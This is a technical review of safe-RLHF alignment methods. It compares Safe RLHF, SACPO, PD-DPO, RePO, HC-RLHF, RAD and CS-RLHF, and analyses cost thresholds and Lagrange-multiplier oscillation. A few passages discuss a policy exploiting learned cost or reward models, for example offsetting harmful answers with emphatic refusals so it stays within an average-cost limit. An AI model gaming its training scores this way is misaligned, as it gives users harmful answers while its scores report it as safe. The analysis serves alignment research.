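A released model is fixed, and its developers have already tuned it. With a retrained baseline, researchers can match the data and starting model, but they may tune it less carefully than their own method. This makes the LARA result more convincing, because the Safe RLHF model that the researchers trained had the best balance under both judges even though they had an incentive to favor their own method. Safe RLHF did have the advantage of changing the model's weights, which LARA avoids by design.

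None of these studies tested a released SafeDPO model. The PD-DPO researchers ran SafeDPO's code but skipped a preliminary training stage that SafeDPO's developers recommend, and it did worse than PD-DPO. The LARA researchers wrote their own version. By the Beaver scores, best-of-20 sampling was more helpful than that version and about as harmless, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two about the same. These results may understate what SafeDPO can do.

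The claimed savings in training compute are hard to compare. Huang and colleagues estimate that Safe RLHF takes 40 to 60 hours, based on another PPO method that took 20. Dai and colleagues themselves report 10 to 20 hours per round, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* cites them as using eight 80 GB GPUs. Together, these figures imply 80 to 160 GPU-hours per round, far more than MoCAN's 15. But MoCAN borrowed its reward and cost models and trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, so dropping PPO accounts for only part of the saving. LARA moves computation from training to use, since every answer requires 20 candidates and two scores for each. For a busy chatbot, that could soon take more compute than training would have.

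### Why the rankings disagree

Two comparisons of SACPO with Beaver-v3 contradict each other. Wachi and colleagues found SACPO better on both helpfulness and harmlessness. In the PD-DPO study's tests on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, Beaver-v3 beat PD-DPO, which beat SACPO. Both studies used the released Beaver-v3, and the PD-DPO study also used the released SACPO model, so differences in training are unlikely to explain the reversal. The test prompts and judges are a more likely cause.

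Wachi and colleagues tested SACPO's helpfulness on 129 ordinary requests and its safety on 83 hostile ones. They used separate prompts because, in early trials, they thought GPT-4 overrated the helpfulness of safety-trained models. The PD-DPO paper used the same safety-sensitive prompts for both, and GPT-4 tended to rate the safer models as more helpful. The SACPO test is a better guide to helpfulness for a chatbot that mostly handles ordinary requests. But it is small, and with 83 prompts the margin of error on the safety win rate can be as much as 11 percentage points either way.

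Across the methods and multipliers tested in the LARA study, the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness ratings was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the Beaver models. GPT-4o-mini also gave best-of-20 sampling about the same ratings whether λ was 0, 0.6 or 2. The study concludes that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities, and it recommends the Beaver scores for measuring the trade-off. That may be right, but the penalty could also have changed features that affect the Beaver scores and matter to hardly anyone. Human ratings of the same responses would help decide between these explanations.

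The Beaver models are also biased evaluators. Safe RLHF trained Beaver-v1 to do well on the first-round reward and cost scores, and MoCAN used those scores to label its pairs. A model can improve such scores by exploiting their errors, and a test based on the same scores would count that as progress. The adaptive version of PD-DPO has a milder form of this problem because it learned from one Beaver cost model and was evaluated with another.

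The Beaver reward score may also be a weak test of helpfulness on these prompts. Training π_r on only 1% of the helpfulness pairs, or about 270, reduced the final PD-DPO model's average reward from 0.14 to −0.69. This drop is small compared with the standard deviation of rewards for individual responses in the C-DPO study, which was about 6. Harmlessness, measured as the negative of the cost, rose from 10.60 to 12.12.

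Shared training data makes these comparisons more informative, because better data made a larger difference than the algorithm in most of Ji and colleagues' runs on PKU-SafeRLHF. But other training details still differ. SACPO's released model and PD-DPO with λ = 4 both use β/λ = 0.025, so their harmlessness stages minimize the same loss on much the same data, yet PD-DPO scored better. The two projects used different learning rates, and PD-DPO began its second stage from the original model rather than from π_r. If such details can produce a gap between two versions of the same objective, a similar gap between two different methods is weak evidence about which objective is better.

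No method consistently performs best. Safe RLHF performed worse than SACPO and MoCAN but better than LARA, and it performed better than PD-DPO on one set of prompts and worse on another. The successful SACPO, MoCAN and PD-DPO models were mostly trained with a constant λ, which fits the theory that a fixed weight is enough once developers have found a good one.

The PD-DPO study also compares fixed and adaptive multipliers directly, but its results conflict. It reports that the adaptive version, after less than an hour on four GPUs, was much better than the λ = 2 model it started from and also beat P-SACPO. In the threshold tests, however, the adaptive model scored −3.05 for harmlessness and −9.96 for helpfulness at the chosen threshold. Elsewhere, the study reports scores of 10.60 and 0.14 for the fixed λ = 3 model, using the same Beaver models and test set. Unless one set of numbers contains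 an error, the fixed multiplier did better on both measures.

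## How the cost threshold is chosen and what an average limit permits

Choosing a threshold instead of a penalty weight helps only if the threshold is easier to justify. Outsiders could debate a rule such as "no more than one response in a thousand may be unsafe" and then check whether a model meets it. But most thresholds in published work are numbers on a learned scale, and readers need to do some arithmetic to see what they allow.

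### Where the thresholds came from

Dai and colleagues used a threshold of 0 in the first round of Safe RLHF and −3 in the second and third. Zero makes sense because training on the safety labels pushes the scores of safe responses below it and those of unsafe responses above it. The choice of −3 is harder to explain. They introduced the setting d, the threshold with its sign reversed, to control the probability of harmful responses, but their equations don't connect any value of d with a particular probability.

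The threshold may also have affected the result less than it should in theory. Beaver-v1 was trained with a limit of zero, but Liu and colleagues measured its average cost at −11.64 on their test prompts. In theory, the best policy gives up only as much helpfulness as it needs to meet the limit, so a fully converged run should have had an average cost much closer to zero and more helpful answers. The different prompts may explain part of the gap. The multiplier also started at 1 in that round and had a low learning rate, so the penalty may still have been larger than the limit required when training ended.

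*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* sets the threshold to zero in its equations "for simplicity". For the adaptive version of PD-DPO, the researchers tried several thresholds and kept one for its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. This is sensible, but a developer would choose a fixed penalty weight the same way.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit relative to the reference model, as Huang and colleagues did. It requires an improvement of 10 points. Because the reference model's average cost was close to zero, the paper gives its Safe RLHF baseline a matching threshold of −10. The strictness of such a limit depends on the reference model, so a model 10 points better than a very dangerous one may still be dangerous.

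Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) chose thresholds more empirically in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained policies on combinations of several reward models and looked for the point on each model's scale beyond which a higher score went with worse measured quality. They then used Lagrange multipliers to hold each score near that point. The points shifted when the reward models were correlated, so measuring each model separately wasn't enough. They also developed a way to search for the points during a single training run.

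Their limits follow from evidence about when a score stops being trustworthy, which is a better basis than a round number. A developer could do something similar for harm by checking how far the cost can fall before people stop noticing any improvement. That would establish how far to trust the cost model, but someone would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable. Of the thresholds above, zero comes from the labeling scheme and the rest come from tuning or from a margin that seemed large enough, so none starts from such a decision.

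### What an average of −3 allows

The cost model's own formula gives −3 a meaning for a single response. The predicted probability that an annotator would call the response unsafe is

$$\sigma(-3)=\frac{1}{1+e^{3}}\approx 4.7\%$$

Even this figure is approximate, because the pairwise part of the loss stretches the cost scale to separate two responses that are both safe or both unsafe.

The threshold applies to the average cost, and very different policies can have the same average. Suppose one policy's responses all score −3, while another's score −5 in 90% of cases and +15 in the other 10%. The second policy's average is also 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 15 = −3.

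| Measure | Every response at −3 | 90% at −5, 10% at +15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −3 | −3 |
| Predicted share of unsafe responses | 4.7% | 10.6% |
| Average violation of a zero limit, with safe responses counted as 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth | −3 | 15 |

The second policy gives an almost certainly unsafe response one time in ten, and a limit of −3 on the average doesn't distinguish it from the first.

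More generally, if safe responses score −s and unsafe ones score u, the largest share of unsafe responses that an average of −3 allows is

$$p=\frac{s-3}{s+u}$$

If safe responses score −5 and unsafe responses score 15, the limit allows 10% of responses to be unsafe. If safe responses score −10 instead, the share rises to 28%, even though the unsafe responses are just as harmful. A policy could therefore give a larger share of harmful answers and stay within the limit by making its refusals more emphatic, if the cost model scores emphatic refusals lower. With safe responses at −12 and unsafe responses at 3, the limit allows 60% of responses to be unsafe.

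Peng and colleagues call this problem "safety compensation". In their example, a policy answers two prompts, and the responses have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though one of the two responses is unsafe. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, its average cost on test prompts was −6.92, but the cost model still rated 23% of its responses unsafe.

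### Charging only for violations

Peng and colleagues address this with rectified policy optimization (RePO), which counts every safe response as zero, however low its cost:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C,0)\big]$$

In the two-prompt example, the average violation is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, and making the safe response safer cannot reduce it. The average violation is zero only if every response the policy can give has a cost of zero or less. RePO therefore returns to the strict constraint that Dai and colleagues first stated and then relaxed.

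In each training step, RePO divides the sampled responses into safe and unsafe ones. It trains on the safe ones for reward alone. For the unsafe ones, it combines the reward and cost losses with weights 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), as Safe RLHF does for all responses. It then raises the penalty:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\min\big(\lambda+\alpha\,\overline{\max(C,0)},\;\lambda_{\max}\big)$$

The bar stands for the average over the batch. Since violations are never negative, λ can't fall. Peng and colleagues point out that λ isn't a Lagrange multiplier in the usual sense, because Slater's condition is likely to fail for a constraint this strict. A language model nearly always has some chance of producing an unsafe response, so in a long enough run λ should rise to its cap and stay there. RePO then uses a fixed penalty weight, though only for unsafe responses.

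RePO steadily reduced the number of unsafe responses in each batch from the model that training with an average limit had failed to make safer. Peng and colleagues also compared finished models. The cost model's figures below come from the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, while GPT-4 judged responses to a partly different set of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
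|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
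| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO produced the largest share of safe responses from both starting models, according to both the cost model and GPT-4, and its average reward rose slightly. GPT-4's evaluation is stronger evidence because the researchers also used the cost model for training.

However, the table also suggests that, in practice, safe responses don't often mask unsafe ones in the average. Models with a lower average cost nearly always had a larger share of safe responses. The only exception is a pair whose averages differ by less than 0.1 and whose safe shares differ by less than one percentage point. The average was therefore a good guide to the share in these runs, and a limit of −13 might have brought Safe RLHF close to RePO's result. Peng and colleagues don't report such a run. They describe the comparison with Safe RLHF as an ablation, a test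 that changes only one component. For Alpaca-7B, however, they used a Safe RLHF model that the Peking University team had already trained and released, so other training details also differed.

### Allowing for uncertainty about the average

An average measured on a sample of responses may be lower than the true average. Chittepu and colleagues' earlier method, high-confidence safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), deals with this in two stages. During training, it requires

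$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C]+K\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C]\le\tau$$

where τ is the threshold and the hats mark the sample average and sample standard deviation of the cost. The factor K grows with the required confidence and shrinks as the samples get larger. After training, the method tests the model on held-out prompts. It adds a margin from Student's t-test to the measured average and releases the model only if the total is within the threshold. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

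With a 90% confidence level, the method should have at most a 10% chance of releasing a model whose average cost is over the limit. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, but attackers have reason to write prompts that don't. It also covers only the average of a learned cost. The policy with 10% of its responses at +15 has a standard deviation of 6, so a test on 4,000 prompts would add a margin of only about 0.12 to its average of −3. The upper bound would be −2.88, so the policy would easily pass a test with a limit of zero.

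The training stage treats that policy more strictly. With batches of 64 responses and 4,000 test prompts, the formula for K gives about 0.69. The left side of the constraint is then −3 + 0.69 × 6, or about 1.1, which is over the limit. The policy that always scores −3 has no spread, so it passes. This protection comes from the small batch size; with 1,024 responses in a batch, K would be about 0.2 and both policies would meet the limit.

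Penalizing the standard deviation has another odd effect. In the training gradient, it amounts to an extra charge for each response of

$$\lambda K\,\frac{(C-\mathbb{E}[C])^2}{2\,\mathbb{S}[C]}$$

apart from a constant. A response much safer than average incurs this charge just as a much more harmful one does. The ordinary cost penalty still favors safer responses overall until they are far below the average, about 1.4 standard deviations when K is 0.7. Beyond that point, the combined penalty rises as a response gets safer. RePO has no such reversal, since it charges nothing for any safe response.

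Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee by training Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, 30 times on samples of 1,000 prompts. None of the resulting models exceeded the limit, so the true failure rate is probably below 10%, which is consistent with the guarantee. But every model also passed the held-out test, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably the test rejects models that exceed the limit.

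Chittepu and colleagues also varied the threshold for Llama-3.2-3B, using 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts. HC-RLHF met all five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. The researchers ran each setting only once and acknowledge that a single trial can't establish a failure rate. HC-RLHF also uses a stricter limit in training than the stated one to allow for uncertainty, so Safe RLHF might have met −9 with a slightly lower threshold. Since the researchers trained the cost model without safety labels, none of the five limits corresponds to a known level of harm.

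### Limiting the worst responses

Developers who worry about rare but serious harm can limit the upper end of the cost distribution directly. Chittepu and colleagues' later method, risk-sensitive alignment via dominance (RAD), compares the policy's costs with the reference model's after sorting each set from lowest to highest. Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of responses don't exceed, so that Q(0.9) separates the worst tenth from the rest. RAD requires

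$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

with κ = 10 in the experiments. The weights w(q) determine which part of the distribution matters. Equal weights treat all responses alike. Putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a constraint based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst responses. For the worst tenth, CVaR is −3 for the first of the two invented policies and 15 for the second.

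The name refers to stochastic dominance, in which one policy's sorted costs are at least as low as the other's at every point. Lower costs on the policy's least harmful responses therefore can't offset higher costs on its most harmful ones. To train toward dominance, the method estimates the cost quantiles from sampled responses and gives each response credit for every quantile that its cost doesn't exceed. The size of each credit comes from a smooth measure of the gap between the two cost distributions, computed with optimal transport, which finds how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement.

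The constraint is weaker than dominance, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. It counts improvements but ignores the parts of the cost distribution where the policy has become worse. Suppose that 90% of the reference model's responses cost 0 and the rest cost 10, while the new policy's responses cost −12 and 20 in the same proportions. The improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies κ = 10, even though the cost of the worst tenth has doubled.

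With equal weights, RAD's constraint is looser than an ordinary limit on the average. The average cost in this example fell by only 9.8 points, so a rule requiring a 10-point drop would have rejected the policy. Any policy that does lower the average by 10 points also satisfies RAD's constraint. Chittepu and colleagues expect the places where the policy is worse to disappear as training converges. If they do, the equal-weight version is equivalent to the average limit, and any extra protection must come from weighting high costs more heavily.

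The results mostly fit this reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each set of weights. The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 92% for RAD with equal weights, which had a standard deviation of 5 points. CVaR weights reached 97%, and three of the four schemes that increase the weight gradually reached about 96%. A version that concentrates on a single quantile did worst, at 88%, and varied a lot between runs. Because the cost model learned only from comparisons, its boundary between safe and unsafe is somewhat arbitrary, but it was the same for every method.

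The CVaR model is the best evidence that average cost can be misleading. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, yet its worst responses were less harmful and more of its responses counted as safe. Under a limit on average cost alone, Safe RLHF's model would look better. The CVaR model was less helpful, however, as the reward model more often gave Safe RLHF's responses the higher score. By the same measure, three versions with gradually increasing or equal weights, and one based on an insurance formula, were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

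Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that they hadn't used in training. The version with the clearest advantage won 30.4% of its comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 20.7% and tied the rest. CVaR won 28.6% and lost 24.9%, a gap well within the variation between runs. The version with equal weights won 38.0% and lost 39.8%. Emphasizing high costs seems to help somewhat on unfamiliar attacks, but much less than any kind of safety training does. Safe RLHF beat the untreated model by 68.1% to 11.5%.

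### A fixed penalty above the limit

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* leaves the average in place and changes how the method enforces it. The objective of CS-RLHF, as the researchers call their method, is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-b,\;0\big)$$

with a constant λ. This looks similar to RePO's objective, but here the method averages the costs before it discards negative values. In the two-prompt example, the average of −2.5 is below a limit of zero, so there is no penalty for the unsafe answer. The researchers say explicitly that they enforce safety on average because a limit on every response would make training brittle.

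When the cost is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a response is unsafe, safe responses have less room to offset unsafe ones in the average because no response can score below zero. An average limit of 0.05 would allow at most 5% of responses to score 1, which brings the threshold closer to a limit on the rate of harm.

The published settings list thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, which no policy could meet on a cost scale that starts at zero. Taken literally, they would keep the penalty on throughout training at a fixed weight of 20. The minus signs may only reflect a convention in the code, since elsewhere the researchers treat 0.5 as the border between safe and unsafe. But even an average limit of 0.5 would allow half of all responses to be certainly unsafe if the other half scored zero.

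The researchers present the fixed penalty as a way to avoid tuning a multiplier. Exact penalty theory partly supports this. At the best multiplier λ*, the Lagrangian of any policy is at most the best objective achievable within the limit, so a policy that exceeds the limit by v can gain at most λ*v over the best compliant policy. A fixed penalty subtracts λv from that policy's objective. If λ is larger than λ*, the penalty exceeds any possible gain, so the best policy stays within the limit. If λ is smaller than λ*, the penalty is too weak and gives the same result as an ordinary fixed weight.

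The earlier invented example, with a limit of −0.6 and λ* ≈ 0.57, shows the difference:

| λ | Chance of complying with an ordinary fixed weight | Chance of complying with a penalty only above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 20% |
| 1 | under 0.01% | 20% |
| 100 | practically zero | 20% |

A penalty that applies only above the limit is easier to set than an ordinary weight, which has to be almost exactly right. The penalty only has to be large enough, because it disappears once the policy complies. Developers still need to know roughly how large λ* might be.

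Any policy that is safely within the limit can be used to estimate an upper bound on λ*. In the example, constant refusal has an average cost of −1, which is 0.4 below the limit, and an objective of about −0.07 after the KL penalty. No policy can have an objective above 1, so λ* is at most (1 + 0.07)/0.4, or about 2.7. The theorem in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a cruder rule, which guarantees that the policy exceeds the limit by no more than ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. For ε = 0.01 in this example, λ would have to be at least 100. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If they can be as low as −R_max, the required λ doubles.

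The researchers chose λ by trying several values and picking one that balanced safety and helpfulness, rather than by using the theorem. They list this choice as a limitation because it depends on the task. When they let λ vary between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. With λ fixed at 30, every response met the safety threshold, but many became less helpful.

In theory, raising a penalty that is already above λ* shouldn't change the best policy, so the drop in helpfulness suggests that training behaved differently from the theory. Noise is probably one reason. The method applies the penalty when the average cost of a small batch exceeds the limit, and the published settings use only four prompts per GPU. Even when the true average is within the limit, some batches will exceed it by chance, and each of them triggers a push toward safety in proportion to λ. A very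 large penalty can then make the policy more cautious than the limit requires. CS-RLHF therefore removes the rule for updating the multiplier, but λ still needs tuning.

Another experiment separates the effect of the penalty from that of the new cost model. The researchers trained policies with each combination of the two cost models and the two objectives. Human evaluators judged the policies' responses to the team's own prompts and to JailbreakBench, an outside set of 200 attacks.

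| Cost model | Objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe and helpful, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

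Each change helped, the new cost model slightly more than the new objective, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Safety scores on JailbreakBench from WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, followed a similar pattern, rising from 53.0% safe in the first row to 93.5% in the last.

The cost scale could explain part of the last jump, since costs between 0 and 1 have little influence unless the multiplier is large. The fixed penalty was 20 from the start. If the Lagrangian runs started with λ near 1, as Dai and colleagues' runs did, their penalty may have been too weak for most of the training. Repeating them with a higher starting λ would show how much of the jump this explains.

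*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also applies its penalty to individual responses, but only after training, through best-of-N sampling with ten candidates and a score of R − λ max(C − b, 0). The method scores each candidate separately, so a safe one can't offset an unsafe one. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the selected CS-RLHF responses safe, compared with 49 when the candidates came from Safe RLHF. If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen response can exceed the limit by only a small amount. This is closer than any limit on the average to the strict constraint that Dai and colleagues started from. As with LARA, however, each answer takes more compute to generate.

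## Training records: whether the multiplier oscillates

Each update adds a multiple of the current violation to the Lagrange multiplier λ, so λ depends on the whole history of training as well as what the policy is doing now. Suppose the average cost is 4 points over the threshold, then 2 over, 1 over, 1 under and 2 under. With the additive rule, a step size of 0.1 and a starting value of 0.5, λ moves to 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9. It peaks at the last step before the cost falls below the threshold. When the policy is at its safest, in the final step, λ is still as high as it was after the worst violation.

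When the multiplier λ oscillates, it can stay high after the policy has met the harmfulness limit, which can make the policy more cautious than necessary. Later, λ can still be low when harmful answers return. Depending on when training stops, the final model can refuse too much or exceed the limit.

### Damping the swings

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the standard multiplier update as what control engineers call an integral controller, which acts on the sum of past errors. In one of their runs, a simulated robot had to press buttons under a cost limit of 200. The cost and the multiplier rose and fell throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

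They build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr that treats training as continuous motion. Let x be the policy's parameters, f the loss it minimizes, g the cost minus the threshold, and α the multiplier's learning rate. Combining the two updates gives

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g(x) = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy toward the limit, and a larger α makes the pull stronger. The matrix A acts as friction, and with too little of it the policy swings past the limit instead of settling there. In RLHF, the KL penalty adds friction because it pulls harder the further the policy moves from the reference model.

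A slower multiplier reduces the swings, and the usual convergence proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy. But Stooke and colleagues point out that the policy may then violate the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect. Their remedy is to let λ respond to the present violation and its trend as well as to the total. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this proportional-integral-derivative (PID) update as

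$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; K_P\, g_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D \max(0,\, g_k - g_{k-1})\big), \qquad I_k = \max(0,\, I_{k-1} + g_k)$$

The developer sets the three K coefficients. Suppose past violations add up to 10 and the average cost has just fallen to 2 points below the threshold. With only the integral term and K_I = 0.1, λ is 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 0.8. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.3 subtracts 0.6, so λ drops to 0.2 as soon as the policy becomes safe. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is climbing, even if the cost is still below the threshold.

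In the spring equation, the proportional term adds K_P∇g∇gᵀ to the friction matrix, which cannot reduce the friction and does not change the final solution. The derivative term anticipates changes in the cost, but it also weakens the existing friction, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may be prone to instability.

According to *CSPO* (2026), the PID method also divides the policy's objective by 1 + λ. Safe RLHF does the same but has no proportional or derivative term, so it limits the size of the policy's steps without correcting the multiplier's lag.

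Experiments with simulated robots give clearer evidence that PPO-Lagrangian oscillates than that PID control fixes the problem. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports that the cost swung more widely around the limit with PPO-Lagrangian than with constrained policy optimization, and that the PID version spent less of its training far over the limit. In the final results, however, plain PPO-Lagrangian ended within the cost limit on 14 of 20 navigation tasks, and the PID version on only nine. On six tasks with a speed limit, the PID version met the cost limit on all six and the plain version on five.

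Spoor and colleagues also found that the ordinary update oscillates and that PID can reduce the oscillation only with careful tuning. They conclude that PID "shifts the problem of stability rather than solves it", because it is sensitive to its own coefficients and didn't consistently perform better.

They also compared an automatically updated multiplier with the best fixed weight. They trained policies on four navigation tasks with many fixed values of λ, using ten random seeds, and identified the value at which the average cost met the limit of 25. On two tasks, the automatic update matched the performance at that value. On the other two it did better, which they attribute to the very different path that training took. So in short training runs of a neural network, a varying penalty can reach a policy that the best constant penalty doesn't, even though the two objectives have the same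 optimum in theory. It is unclear whether this carries over to language models, because a chatbot is already competent when this training starts, whereas a robot learns its task from scratch.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller, which estimates the disturbances acting on the cost and compensates for them. The PID and ordinary updates are special cases of it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls instability a widely recognized problem even with a single multiplier, and finds it worse when a network outputs a different multiplier for each situation. Training a chatbot with a separate harm penalty for every prompt could cause the same problem.

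### Records from language models

Published records of λ during language-model training are few and short. The curve in *Safe RLHF* covers only the first of three rounds, which was the least likely to show repeated swings because its multiplier had the lowest learning rate. The adaptive run in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* lasted only 20 steps, too few for much more than a single rise and fall.

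The update rule makes the multiplier rise and then fall in any run that starts over the limit and finishes under it, so a single rise and fall is not evidence of oscillation. It doesn't show that the multiplier has converged either, because a run can end during the first overshoot. This may have happened with Beaver-v1, which turned out much safer than its limit required.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Alpaca-7B with the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, which uses multipliers to hold a reward score near a chosen point. The score stayed near that point, but they say in passing that the method introduced the instability inherent to the Lagrangian approach. They don't measure that instability.

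The most direct test is by Li and colleagues, who compared the ordinary update with an "optimistic" one on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. They used Beaver-v1's reward and cost models and about 27,000 training prompts. An optimistic update extrapolates. If g_t is the latest gradient for the multiplier, the update uses

$$2g_t - g_{t-1} = g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1})$$

in place of g_t. If the violation is shrinking, the correction makes λ rise more slowly or start falling sooner. Added up over many steps, the corrections telescope, leaving the usual sum of violations plus one extra copy of the latest one. For an additive multiplier with no floor, this is the proportional-integral controller of Stooke and colleagues with equal coefficients. Li and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of λ and leave the PPO step as it is.

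The optimistic run met the safety constraint with a competitive reward, while the ordinary run ended less safe. In a later evaluation with the same learned scores, the optimistic model scored better on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes that would make the ordinary method unstable. The multiplier's step was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and the policy's learning rate was about five times as high. With λ at 1 and the average cost 2 points over the limit, a step of 0.5 multiplies λ by about 2.7 in one update, while Safe RLHF's largest step would raise it by 8%. The experiment shows that a constrained language model can become unstable and that extrapolation helps when it does. It doesn't measure how often this happens at ordinary settings.

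### The last model and the average model

Li and colleagues motivate their method by distinguishing the last iterate from the average iterate. In the simplest min-max problem, one player chooses x to maximize xy and the other chooses y to minimize it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size α simultaneously, each update multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). They therefore spiral outward for any step size, although the average of all their positions can still approach zero.

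A guarantee about the average policy is of limited use to chatbot developers, who normally release one model. To get the average policy exactly, they would have to keep every saved copy and pick one at random for each answer. If half the copies were too cautious and half too compliant, the average could meet the limit while no single copy was any good.

However, the xy problem has nothing to damp its oscillations, whereas RLHF has the KL penalty. Li and colleagues give a two-response example that includes this penalty, with a weight β of 0.05. A model can give a helpful answer with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.7, or a refusal with a reward of 0 and a cost of −0.3. If p is the chance of the helpful answer, the average cost is p − 0.3, so a limit of zero means p ≤ 0.3. The reference model already has p = 0.3. It is also the best policy, and the right multiplier is 1, since the two responses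 then have the same net score.

Let u be the log-odds of the helpful answer, log(p/(1 − p)), and let s be the multiplier's step size. With the policy step of 0.6 that Li and colleagues use, the ordinary updates are

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + 0.6\,\big[1-\lambda_t - 0.05\,(u_t-u_{\text{ref}})\big], \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\;\lambda_t + s\,(p_t-0.3)\big)$$

They set s to 0.6 as well and plot the result: the ordinary method diverges and the optimistic one converges.

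A stability check, which is not in their paper, shows where the trouble starts. Near the solution, a small change in u changes p by p(1 − p) = 0.21 times as much. Writing δu and δλ for the distances from the solution, the two updates become

$$\begin{pmatrix}\delta u_{t+1}\\ \delta\lambda_{t+1}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.97 & -0.6\\ 0.21s & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta u_t\\ \delta\lambda_t\end{pmatrix}$$

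The determinant of this matrix is 0.97 + 0.126s. Its eigenvalues are complex for all but the smallest steps, so the system spirals, and each update multiplies the size of the swings by the square root of the determinant. The swings grow when the determinant exceeds 1, that is, when s is above 0.03/0.126, or about 0.24.

Those updates are simultaneous, because λ responds to p_t, the policy's behavior before its latest step. If λ instead responds to the new policy, the matrix becomes

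$$\begin{pmatrix}0.97 & -0.6\\ 0.2037s & 1-0.126s\end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is 0.97 whatever the value of s, and the system is locally stable for every step size up to about 31. The following results are for small swings around the solution:

| Update | Multiplier step | Change in the size of the swings per update |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.6 | +2.3% |
| Simultaneous | 0.04 | −1.3% |
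| Multiplier after the policy | 0.6 | −1.5% |
| Simultaneous, with the optimistic correction to λ only | 0.6 | −1.3% |

In the first row, a full cycle takes about 23 updates, and each cycle is about two thirds larger than the one before. A smaller step, a different update order and the optimistic correction each make the swings die out at about the same rate. The general algorithm in Li and colleagues' paper updates the multiplier after the policy, but their argument for divergence uses simultaneous updates. The divergence in their plot fits the simultaneous version.

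Whether the updates to λ and the policy count as simultaneous depends on which policy produced the cost data. PPO samples responses, scores them and then changes the policy. If the developer updates λ after the policy step but uses costs from responses sampled before it, the new λ is still based on the old policy. Safe RLHF uses a moving average of past costs, which adds to the delay. In this example, an average delay of four updates lowers the largest stable step from 0.24 to about 0.06.

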